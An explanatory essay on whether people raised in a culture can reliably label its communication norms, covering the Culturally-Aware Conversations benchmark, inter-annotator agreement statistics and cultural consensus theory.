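# Can people who grew up in a culture reliably label its communication norms, and do their age and gender matter?

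## How people are asked to label a culture's communication norms

A communication norm is a shared expectation about how someone should say something to a given person in a given situation, such as how bluntly a boss may criticise an employee or how hard a host should press food on a guest. These norms differ between cultures. Researchers who want to record them, or to test whether an AI system follows them, often recruit a few people who grew up in each culture and ask them to pick the fitting reply to a remark. The researchers then use the choices of these recruits, called annotators, to compute a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. Anthropologists, linguists, social psychologists and survey researchers have all studied how reliable such judgements are and whether the annotator's age and gender matter.

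*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing language models. In one item, an employee asks the boss after a meeting for thoughts on a slide deck. The boss thinks the slides have too much text and no clear visuals, and there are five possible replies, ordered from mildest to harshest. In the first, the boss suggests that the deck "might benefit" from changes, "if possible". The second is nearly as soft and ends with "if you don't mind". In the third, the boss names the faults and says the deck needs some revisions. In the fourth, the boss calls the slides overloaded and wants them redone. In the fifth, the boss calls the deck "horribly text-cluttered" and orders the employee to revise it right away. An annotator from Japan and one from the Netherlands each use a drop-down menu to choose the reply that fits a boss in their own country,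 then go on to the next row of the spreadsheet.

### The Culturally-Aware Conversations study

Most tests of cultural awareness in language models resemble trivia quizzes about customs and traditions. Havaldar and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to test style instead, meaning how a speaker expresses a message, such as directly or politely. They assume that the right style depends on the situation, the relationship between the speakers and the culture. With the help of four professors of cultural psychology, behavioural science and communication, they chose six situations in which the ideal reply should vary a good deal between cultures, and matched each to one axis of style. The axis for offering food runs from insistence to yielding, the one for talking about one's own accomplishments from pride to shame, and the one for critical feedback, as in the slide-deck item, from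 politeness to rudeness. The other three axes run from directness to indirectness, gratitude to expectation, and self-disclosure to secrecy.

The researchers combined each of the six situations with eight relationships, making 48 conversations: husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, coworkers, neighbours, friends, and strangers. For each conversation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short scenario, a fixed opening remark and five replies spread along the axis, 240 replies in all. The researchers checked every reply and edited about 30 to sound natural, but some awkward wording remains, such as "fewer text" in the mildest comment on the slide deck. All the text is in English, so an annotator from Japan judges politeness without the honorific forms that express much of it in Japanese.

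Havaldar and colleagues had 24 annotators label the conversations, three for each of eight countries: America, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria. Eight were volunteers from the researchers' university, and the other 16 were selected by nationality from Prolific, a paid research panel. The researchers told them to consider "the cultural dynamics of the culture you grew up in" and to select the most stylistically appropriate reply for that culture. Annotators took 42 minutes on average, less than a minute per conversation. The researchers also collected every annotator's age and gender but did not analyse the labels by either.

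If all 24 people labelled all 48 conversations, the dataset is based on 1,152 choices. By comparison, *AraBehave*, the Arabic benchmark introduced in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), is based on 29,214 judgements by native speakers.

The researchers number the replies from 1 to 5 and turn the three choices into a reference label by computing an accepted range, which is the mean of the choices plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, that range holds the middle half of the values. They use a range because they think no conversation has a single wholly correct style. They then give a model the scenario, the five replies and the country, and ask it to pick the reply that best fits that country's norms. The pick counts as correct if it falls inside the range after rounding, so a range from 1.25 to 2.67 admits replies 1, 2 and 3.

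Havaldar and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The averages below are calculated from the five models' scores. For China and Korea, they differ by less than a point from the paper's averages, which do not match the scores in its own columns.

| Country | Average accuracy | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| America | 64.2% | 56.3% | 70.8% |
| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3% | 72.9% |
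| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| China | 55.8% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| Korea | 52.1% | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8% | 54.2% |

The researchers conclude that the models adapt best to Western norms. The gap between America and India amounts to about seven conversations out of 48. More importantly, the conclusion assumes that the labels are equally good in every country. A low score on India could mean that the model doesn't know how people there talk to one another, or that the three annotators' choices don't accurately reflect how they talk.

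### What the labels should capture

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules about what is fitting and what people may, must or must not do. These rules can differ between members and between situations. A remark that suits a grandparent may be insolent from a grandchild, so people couldn't judge whether it was appropriate if a dataset left out the relationship.

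Norms can differ from what people usually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but not because others expect it. A norm can also exist where the behaviour it requires is rare. Among the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine, starving hunters went out alone and avoided receiving gifts so that they would not have to share. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and missed the norm that explained the hunters' behaviour.

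Private approval is also a poor substitute. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think one ought to (a normative expectation). Both expectations are beliefs about other people and can be mistaken. In interviews Robyn Dawes reported in 1972, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would.

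An annotator looking at the slide deck could therefore be answering any of three questions: how bosses in their country usually talk, how they themselves think a boss should talk (a personal judgement), or how most people in their country think a boss should talk (a perceived norm). Havaldar and colleagues asked annotators for the reply most appropriate "for your culture", which points towards the perceived norm. In the body of the paper, however, they describe the annotators as choosing by their personal set of accepted norms and behaviours. Someone who thinks bosses at home are needlessly harsh would pick a milder reply when giving a personal judgement than when reporting the perceived norm, and the spreadsheet would not show which question they had answered.

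Some items also blur the line between style and content. In one, a wife asks her husband whether work has been bothering him. His possible replies range from saying that he is overwhelmingly stressed and frightened about their future to saying that he is managing and nothing serious is going on. Annotators had read in the instructions that all five replies express the same idea, but a husband who gives the last one hides his distress from his wife. An annotator who picks it may be thinking mainly about what spouses should tell each other and only secondarily about phrasing.

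### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable to the extent that other annotators, or the same ones later, would give it again. It is valid to the extent that it captures the norm the researchers set out to record. Suppose three university students from one country, none of whom has worked in an office, label the slide-deck item. They have all picked up the idea that a good boss softens criticism, and they all choose the mildest reply. But in that country's offices, bosses name faults plainly, employees expect this and think it right, and a boss who hedged would seem evasive. Three more students would probably choose the mildest reply again, so the label is reliable even though it is wrong.

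Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare coders to witnesses. When witnesses disagree, a third party can hardly work out what happened, but two witnesses who agree may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model rated the same documents five times for qualities such as concern about safety, and its ratings were almost identical each time. A model that consistently misread a document would also produce near-identical ratings, and the researchers warn that consistency is not validity. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) argues that human coders, too, can consistently agree on the wrong thing.

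Agreement means something slightly different for norms than for most annotation. When coders sort sentences into grammatical categories, Artstein and Poesio explain, consistent results show that the coders have understood the written guidelines in the same way. The standard advice is therefore to write detailed, step-by-step guidelines and fix them in advance. Researchers studying norms can follow that advice only so far, because the agreement they want to measure has to come from the culture. If guidelines told annotators how a Korean employee ought to address a boss, the annotators would agree closely, but only because they had followed the guidelines. This is why the instructions in Havaldar and colleagues' study are only a few sentences long. Disagreement under such short instructions is hard to interpret, because the task may have been vague or the annotators may have grown up with different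 norms.

Testing validity requires some comparison beyond the annotators' own choices. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several such tests from measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with how scores relate to concepts. Content validity is whether a measure covers all the relevant aspects of its target. The food conversations do poorly on this test because every item consists of one opening remark and one reply. In some cultures, as Havaldar and colleagues point out, a guest should refuse at first and accept later, and the items have no room for a refusal and a second offer. Hypothesis validity is whether the measurements support what researchers already have reason to believe. The dataset does better on this test, since the Dutch annotators favoured directness and the Japanese annotators politeness, as earlier research would predict. This support is modest,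 because a difference between whole countries is little evidence that the label on a particular item is right. The annotators may also know their country's reputation and have labelled accordingly. A test of predictive validity would be more convincing. It could, for example, check whether employees in each country take offence at the replies that the labels rule out, but it would need evidence from real conversations.

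### Measuring agreement

Reliability is easier to quantify. Havaldar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between their annotators, though their design would allow several. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the measures available to language researchers.

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by chance, and how much depends on the task. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two options and a fifth of the time when there are five. If three people choose at random among five replies, at least two of them will pick the same reply, giving it a majority, for 52% of items.

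Cohen's kappa, which applies to two annotators, corrects for this. It compares the agreement the annotators reached with the agreement one would expect if each had kept to his or her usual proportions of labels but assigned them blindly:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the two disagree more often than they would by chance.

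In a hypothetical example, annotators A and B read 40 conversations and decide whether a soft or a plain reply fits each one better. They both choose "soft" for 18 conversations and "plain" for 14, and they disagree on the other eight. Observed agreement is therefore 32 out of 40, or 0.80. A chooses "soft" 20 times (0.5 of the conversations) and B chooses it 24 times (0.6). If they were choosing independently, both would say "soft" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and "plain" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

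Suppose the same two people label 40 conversations from a culture where softness is nearly always right, and they again disagree on eight.

| | Balanced labels | Lopsided labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "soft" | 18 | 31 |
| Both choose "plain" | 14 | 1 |
| A "soft", B "plain" | 2 | 2 |
| A "plain", B "soft" | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.11 |

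Because both annotators now label most items "soft", they would agree on 78% of items even if they assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Agreement of 80% is barely higher, so kappa drops to 0.11.

The effect is just as large in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit for breeding by examining its left eye. They agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all the verdicts were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that versions of kappa for several annotators are also lower when one answer is much more common than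 the others.

Some statisticians treat this as a defect and have proposed replacements. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, because reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart. When one category dominates, a person who chose it every time without reading would still agree with the others most of the time, so reliability depends on whether annotators agree on the rare cases. In the lopsided example, A and B said "plain" ten times in total but agreed on it for only one conversation, so they showed almost no shared sense of when plainness is called for. Even if the low value is justified, it creates a difficulty for research on norms, because a strong norm makes labels lopsided. Havaldar and colleagues, for example, found that the labels from Nigeria strongly emphasized food and gifts in every kind of relationship. If annotators from two countries agree equally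 often, the country with the more uniform norm will tend to get the lower kappa, and a reader who ranked the countries by kappa could mistake the firmest norm for the least reliable label. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each category alongside kappa, which would reveal this problem.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by counting the pairs that agree. Three annotators form three pairs, so an item scores 1 if all three choose the same reply, 1/3 if only two do, and 0 if all differ. The observed agreement is the average score over all items, and the expected agreement is calculated from how common each label is across all annotators.

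Fleiss' kappa, though, treats every disagreement as equally serious, even when the five replies are ordered by politeness. Choices of 1, 2 and 2 get the same score as choices of 1, 5 and 5, although the annotators nearly agree in the first case and disagree in the second about whether the boss should be gentle or brutal. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for the distance between labels, using a measure the researcher chooses. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With squared distance, the three pairs of labels contribute 1, 1 and 0 to the observed disagreement in the first case, and 16, 16 and 0 in the second. Alpha can also be calculated when annotators skip items. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends the version of alpha for ordered categories when three or more judges use a scale from 1 to 5. Its advice is for AI models acting as judges, but the arithmetic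 is the same for people, so it also applies to three annotators choosing among five ordered replies.

When annotators give numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between annotators or noise. Its several versions can give quite different results. If one annotator always chooses a reply one step more polite than another does, their agreement is perfect when measured for consistency, which ignores that constant difference, but not when measured for absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest computing both and treating a gap between them as a sign of systematic bias. In research on norms, the gap could also be a finding, since a steady one-step difference between older and younger annotators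 could reflect a difference in the norms they hold. Versions also differ in whether they describe a single annotator's ratings or the average of the whole group, and the group version is relevant when the reference label is itself an average.

Researchers have no generally accepted threshold for these measures. A kappa of 0.65 counts as substantial on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which many medical researchers use. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, at first allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67 but later regarded 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art". James cites research arguing that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, and choosing how a boss should criticise a slide deck is surely subjective.

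### Four views of what a label is worth

Researchers disagree about how much an annotator's choice can reveal about a norm. Some think that growing up in a culture qualifies a person to label its norms, much as a native speaker can tell whether a sentence is grammatical. In cultural consensus theory, which comes from anthropology, each member knows the norms only in part, so a trustworthy answer has to be pooled from several people. Perspectivists think that one culture can have several norms, which may differ by age, gender or region, and that a dataset should keep conflicting labels instead of merging them. The most sceptical researchers think that people's judgements are weak evidence of a norm, however many are collected, because people misjudge what those around them do and approve of.

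## The view that growing up in a culture qualifies someone to label its norms

If norms depend on what people expect of one another, as Bicchieri argues, then members of a culture have access to its norms that outsiders lack. An outsider who sits in on office meetings can count the boss's soft and harsh remarks, but has to infer what the employees expected and whether they approved. A member already holds some of the expectations the norm depends on and can report them. However, each member has this direct knowledge only of their own expectations, which limits how well one member can speak for a whole culture.

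Members also know things that they have never put into words. Children pick up much of their community's norms without anyone setting out to teach them, such as how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition. Much of this knowledge works quickly and below awareness, so a member may be unable to state a rule and still notice at once when someone breaks it. That favours showing people several replies and asking which one fits. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of the norms in American and Chinese television shows. Its annotators first wrote down the norms in each clip from scratch. This worked badly because a clip could illustrate many different norms and the writing took too long, so the researchers had annotators correct a list of suggestions instead.

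People can also learn a culture's norms as adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms, adults learn new norms fairly easily when they marry or go from student to faculty. An immigrant who has worked in Dutch offices for ten years may know better how a Dutch boss criticises a slide deck than a Dutch student who has never had a job. The argument from access therefore supports asking people who live by a norm, and growing up in the country is a rough sign that they do.

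### The precedent in linguistics

Linguists have relied on similar knowledge for decades. They test theories of syntax by asking whether a sentence sounds acceptable to a native speaker, usually themselves. For example, "I hate eating sushi" sounds fine, but "I seem eating sushi" does not. Some theorists describe social norms as a grammar of social interaction, since both grammars and norms determine what is acceptable in a group and nobody designed either. If one linguist's judgment is good enough to test a theory of syntax, the judgments of a few people who grew up in a culture might be good enough to label its norms.

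*A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) tested whether linguists' published judgements of sentences match those of people with no special training. The researchers drew 150 pairs of sentence types at random from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading syntax journal. In each pair, the published article had marked one sentence as worse than the other. The researchers wrote eight versions of every sentence and collected judgements from 936 untrained people. In one experiment participants chose the better sentence of each pair, and in two others they rated the sentences separately. One pair was a duplicate. In 141 of the other 149 pairs (95%), participants in the choice experiment significantly preferred the sentence that the article had treated as better. Agreement ranged from 85% to 99% depending on the task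 and the statistical test.

In a later study, *SNAP judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016) tested 100 more pairs from the same journal. When participants gave ratings, 92 of the pairs showed a significant difference in the expected direction. The differences ranged from very large to almost none, with no gap between good sentences and bad ones. The researchers calculated from these results that five speakers can be enough if the linguist is already confident which sentence is better and the speakers judge at least five different examples of each type. If all five agree, at least three quarters of a large sample would probably agree too. Havaldar and colleagues used smaller panels of three and only one wording of each conversation, so an awkward phrase in a single reply could decide a label.

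The success rate in English is also partly due to easy cases. Linzen and Oseki (2018) point out in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* that a random sample of published judgements includes many that no speaker would dispute. They therefore each chose 14 published contrasts that seemed questionable in their own language, Hebrew or Japanese, and added four obvious ones for comparison. The participants, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, had to have spent their first 13 years in the country with parents who spoke the language to them. Their ratings confirmed all the obvious contrasts, but only seven of the 14 doubtful ones in Hebrew and ten of the 14 in Japanese. For instance, a Hebrew phrase for a brown Swiss cow had been ruled out in a published analysis because its adjectives were in the wrong order. Participants rated that order 6.06 out of 7 and the supposedly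 correct order 6.35.

Linzen and Oseki suspect that published judgements are more reliable for English because many linguists speak it and can object to bad examples. A label for Nigeria gets little of this scrutiny if few of the dataset's readers know how Nigerian families talk. Their results also suggest that members of a culture will label some things better than others. In the slide-deck item, ruling out the reply in which the boss calls the deck "horribly text-cluttered" may be like rejecting an obviously bad sentence. Choosing between the two mildest replies is more like judging the order of the adjectives, and a few annotators' choices there deserve much less confidence.

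### How far the analogy holds

Sprouse and colleagues distinguish acceptability from grammaticality. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds, which speakers can perceive. Grammaticality is whether the speaker's mental grammar produces the sentence, which nobody can perceive directly. A grammatical sentence can sound bad because its meaning is implausible or it contains a rare word. An annotator's feeling that a reply is fitting is similarly indirect evidence of the norm. It is arguably even less direct, because a linguist can study a single speaker's grammar, whereas a norm depends on what other people expect, and a member of the culture can be mistaken about that, as Dawes's landlords were.

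The analogy also assumes that people share a sense of what is appropriate about as widely as they share a grammar. Researchers can test this with English, which is spoken in several countries. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 online posts as hateful or not. Five annotators from each country labelled every post, all of them citizens and residents who had spent most of their lives there. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

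One post complained that Malays act "holier than thou". Most of its Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but most of its Singaporean annotators did not. If members of a culture know its norms best, the Singaporeans were right about how the remark comes across in Singapore, and fluent English speakers from elsewhere could not have replaced them. But Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, and a panel of five Singaporeans may not include any Malays.

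Lee and colleagues also compared groups chosen without regard to country. For each post, they randomly drew two groups of five from the 25 annotations and checked whether the groups' majorities matched. Over many repetitions, they matched 81% of the time on average, compared with 78.8% for pairs of countries. Most of the disagreement would therefore have arisen even if nationality made no difference. Singapore and South Africa matched seven percentage points less often than the random groups, a gap far larger than chance would produce. But this gap doesn't isolate the effect of culture, because the researchers recruited Singaporeans through one online platform, Americans through a second, and everyone else through a third.

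Agreement within each country was also low. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States, well below even Krippendorff's earlier, more lenient threshold of 0.67. Hate speech is hard to label. When two of the researchers examined 400 posts on which the countries disagreed, they most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm and the annotators' own opinions on divisive subjects. People may well agree more about how to thank a neighbour. But these annotators had all the background that the view requires, and they agreed far less than speakers do about "I seem eating sushi".

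### How much members correct

The VideoNorms dataset offers a different kind of evidence, because its annotators corrected an AI model's descriptions of their own culture. Varimalla and colleagues took 15-second clips from four American shows, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four comparable Chinese ones. For each clip, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate a norm, such as how colleagues greet each other, a label for whether the characters followed or broke it, and a description of the words and gestures that showed this. Three annotators who grew up in the relevant culture then reviewed each of the 511 American and 500 Chinese items, editing or confirming every field.

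During human review, annotators changed 18% (*The Big Bang Theory*) to 26% (*The Office*) of the fields for the American shows, and 42% (*The Best Partner*) to 53% (*Amazing Night*) for the Chinese shows. The researchers conclude that extracting norms automatically is risky, especially for cultures that are scarce in a model's training data.

It is less clear whether the corrections drew on knowledge of norms. The fields include the start and end times of the event, a description of the setting, and quotations from the dialogue. A foreigner who understood spoken Mandarin well could also have corrected a misheard line. The three Chinese reviewers of an item agreed with one another much less often than the American reviewers did, so some of the edits must reflect differences between annotators. Annotators may also let a plausible suggestion stand even if they would have written something else,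 in which case the edit rate would understate their disagreement with the model. Having Americans who speak Mandarin edit the Chinese clips would have helped to separate these explanations. The study shows that people from the culture changed a great deal, but without such a comparison it does not show how many of the changes required having grown up there.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The most serious challenge to this view is evidence that there may be less local knowledge to have than people suppose. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing, eating and talking, were in each of ten situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview. The researchers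 then averaged the ratings for each of the 150 combinations within each society.

The averages varied far more between situations than between societies. Almost everywhere, people accepted and condemned roughly the same combinations of behavior and situation. The researchers also asked why someone might disapprove, and people in very different societies agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies makes little sense. In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the team says this was surprising because discussions of norms usually focus on cultural differences. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that someone who moves abroad will usually find that the rules for mundane acts are the same as at home.

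If that is true of norms in general, recruiting members of each culture adds little, because a Dutch annotator could label the Japanese items and get most of them right. The differences between societies followed a pattern that an outsider could also learn. Societies that put more weight on individual liberty and on avoiding harm than on loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. An outsider would therefore need to know more than how strict a society is in general, because societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies tended to have looser ones about laughing in a park.

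The size of the contrast between situations and societies depends partly on which items are chosen. A list that includes both kissing at a funeral and talking in a park is bound to show large differences between situations. Havaldar and colleagues instead chose situations in which they expected cultures to differ. Neither list is a fair sample of social life, so neither can be used to determine how much norms vary in general. The participants in the 90 societies were also convenience samples, with an average age of 27 and more students than non-students. The researchers found that students and non-students had similar moral values, and that the samples' values tracked those in representative surveys. But young people with internet access might still be more alike across societies than their grandparents are.

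Eriksson and colleagues also looked at change over time, which matters because this view gives so much weight to childhood. Michele Gelfand and colleagues had collected ratings of 12 of the same behaviours between 2000 and 2003, and 22 societies in the main analysis took part in both surveys. The table shows the average rating change for some of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Average change on the six-point scale | Societies where ratings rose |
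|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95.5% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86.4% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45.5% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 13.6% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18.2% |

Most of these shifts are small, and the overall picture barely changed in twenty years, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on annotators' upbringing. But the shifts went in the same direction in most societies, and two of the larger ones, in arguing and flirting, concern how people deal with each other. Havaldar and colleagues told annotators to consider the culture they grew up in. Someone who left Mexico in 2001 and followed that instruction would describe the Mexico of 2001, and would be somewhat out of date on a few subjects.

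### What only a member could know

The accuracy of language models also casts doubt on the view that growing up in a culture qualifies someone to label its norms, since the models have never grown up anywhere. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus, in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average American rating, and its estimates were closer to the average than any single participant's own ratings were. Three later models did better than 96% to 98.7% of the participants.

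The comparison was not quite even, because the model was instructed to predict the average rating, while the participants only rated how appropriate each act seemed to them. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cursing on a bus may still know that most Americans do. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mainly reporting a shared standard, but a person's own judgement can differ from the norm they perceive. The models' mistakes also resembled one another. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 9, while Americans rated it at 6.43. It also rated waving to a friend in one's own room as fairly inappropriate, an error any American could have caught.

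More importantly, the researchers could score the models only because about 40 Americans had rated each scenario. Members of a culture, as a group, still set the standard, as one would expect if norms consist of their expectations. The study undermines the idea that a single member has privileged knowledge of that standard. Its evidence comes from the United States, however, and models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about that country.

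Defenders of members' knowledge can reply that communication style varies more than public behaviour does. Many rules about public behaviour protect bystanders from noise, indecency or inconvenience, which bother people in much the same way everywhere. In the 90 societies, concerns about inconsiderate or senseless behaviour predicted almost perfectly which situations made a given act inappropriate (a correlation of −0.95). An outsider can work out from the consequences that shouting in a library is inappropriate, but not whether "if you don't mind" sounds courteous or evasive when a boss says it, because that depends on how people there have come to hear it. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether people may talk or argue in a given place, not how they should phrase what they say. They also left hierarchical settings, like the one with the boss in the slide-deck example, for future work, and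 expect concerns about authority and loyalty to matter there.

The reply is plausible, but Havaldar and colleagues' data support it only weakly. The countries in their study differed in style, but the researchers had picked the situations because they expected such differences, and the English replies lacked the honorifics and other forms where growing up in Japan or Korea should matter most. A more direct test would be to ask annotators from each country to guess what annotators from the others chose. If Dutch people could predict Japanese annotators' choices as well as other Japanese people could, growing up in Japan would have added nothing to the labels.

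## The view that each member knows the norms only in part, so answers must be pooled

A person can grow up in a culture and still be wrong about some of its norms. Someone may know how bosses there criticise slide decks but have little idea how a guest should refuse a second helping. Anthropologists have long had to deal with this, because they learn about a culture largely by questioning its members, whom they call informants. Informants often contradict one another, and the anthropologist usually doesn't know the right answers to check theirs against.

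Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed what became known as cultural consensus theory. It estimates both the culture's answers and each informant's knowledge of them from only the pattern of agreement between informants. It assumes that people who know an answer will agree on it, while people who don't will guess, and their guesses will vary. If tennis players and non-players took a quiz on tennis, the players would agree with one another far more often than the non-players would, so an observer who knew nothing about tennis could tell who the players were.

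The anthropologist J. S. Boster had found something similar among the Aguaruna. Boster led informants through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked what kind each plant was. The informants who agreed most with everyone else also gave the most consistent answers when Boster tested them again. Boster took agreement as a sign of knowledge and concluded that women knew more about manioc than men did.

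### Estimating competence from agreement

Romney and colleagues define an informant's cultural competence, D, as the probability that the informant knows the culture's answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know it guesses at random among the L options and is right with probability 1/L. With five options and a competence of 0.7, an informant would know 70% of the answers and guess another 6% correctly, for a total of 76%.

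Two informants with competences D1 and D2 can give the same answer in three ways:

- Both know the answer, which has probability D1·D2.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, which has probability D1(1 − D2)/L + D2(1 − D1)/L.
- Neither knows it and they happen to make the same guess, which has probability (1 − D1)(1 − D2)/L.

These add up to a simple expression for the probability of a match:

match = D1·D2 + (1 − D1·D2)/L

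Solving for the competences gives:

D1·D2 = (L·match − 1)/(L − 1)

Researchers can measure the share of questions that two informants answer the same way. For one pair, this share gives only the product of their competences, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to work out all three competences.

Suppose three annotators from one country each choose among five replies, as in Havaldar and colleagues' study.

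| Annotators | Share of matching choices | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.250 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of annotator 1's competence. This is 0.500 × 0.375 / 0.250 = 0.75, so annotator 1's competence is about 0.87. Dividing the first two products by this competence gives about 0.58 for annotator 2 and 0.43 for annotator 3. With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns, and rarely does one set of competences satisfy them all exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that best fit all the pairs.

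The next step is to infer the answers, giving more weight to the more competent informants. Suppose annotator 1 chooses the second-mildest of the boss's five possible replies about the slide deck, and the other two choose the third-mildest. Given these competences, annotator 1 is 33 times as likely to choose the culture's answer as any particular wrong one. The ratio is 7.8 for annotator 2 and 4.8 for annotator 3, and their combined ratio is about 38 when they agree. If all five replies were equally likely to be the culture's answer beforehand, the third-mildest now has a probability of 51% and the second-mildest 45%. A majority vote would also have chosen the third-mildest, but it would not have shown how close the decision was.

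Romney and colleagues tested the method on a quiz where they knew the answers. They had 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine, mark 40 general knowledge statements as true or false. The competences they estimated from agreement alone had a correlation of 0.93 with those they calculated from the answer key, and the inferred answers were right for 39 of the 40 statements. When they repeated the analysis with only four of the students, two of whom knew little, they still got 37 answers right. These four split evenly on ten statements, which a majority vote could not have settled, but weighting their answers by estimated competence gave the correct answer for seven of the ten.

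A study by Weller, Romney and Orr is somewhat closer to manners than a general knowledge quiz is. They asked people how appropriate different ways of disciplining children were, and used how closely people's answers matched the consensus to predict whether their families used corporal punishment. Most datasets of norms lack this kind of link to behaviour.

### How many people it takes

The competences in the worked example are imprecise. If each annotator labelled 48 conversations, the share of matches for any pair has a standard error of about 0.07. The resulting 95% intervals for competence run from about 0.6 to the maximum of 1 for annotator 1, from 0.35 to 0.8 for annotator 2, and from 0.2 to 0.65 for annotator 3. The gap between the first two annotators could easily be due to chance. A match rate of 0.40 means that annotators 2 and 3 chose the same reply in about 19 of the 48 conversations.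 If they had matched in only 16, the formula would have given annotator 1 an impossible competence of 1.06.

*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) reports Susan Weller's finding that the theory's estimates of competence can vary substantially even among equally knowledgeable people. The paper provides a test of whether the variation is larger than luck would produce, with cut-offs for datasets of various sizes. Researchers should run such a test before dropping or discounting an annotator for low competence.

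The answers are easier to estimate than the informants' competences. For true-or-false questions, Romney and colleagues calculated that settling at least 95% of the questions with 99% confidence in each answer takes nine informants if their average competence is 0.7, 14 if it is 0.6 and 23 if it is 0.5. Survey samples often run to a thousand or more, but Romney and colleagues defend these small numbers on the grounds that the theory makes strict assumptions and is meant for subjects on which a culture largely agrees.

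With five options instead of two, guesses match less often, so each match is better evidence of knowledge. Under the theory's assumptions, three annotators with a competence of 0.7 would produce a correct majority on about 85% of items, a wrong majority on about 4%, and three different answers on the remaining 10% or so. If their competence were 0.5, the majority would be right on 65% of items and wrong on 11%, with no majority on 24%. A panel of three would therefore get most labels right but leave a good number wrong or undecided.

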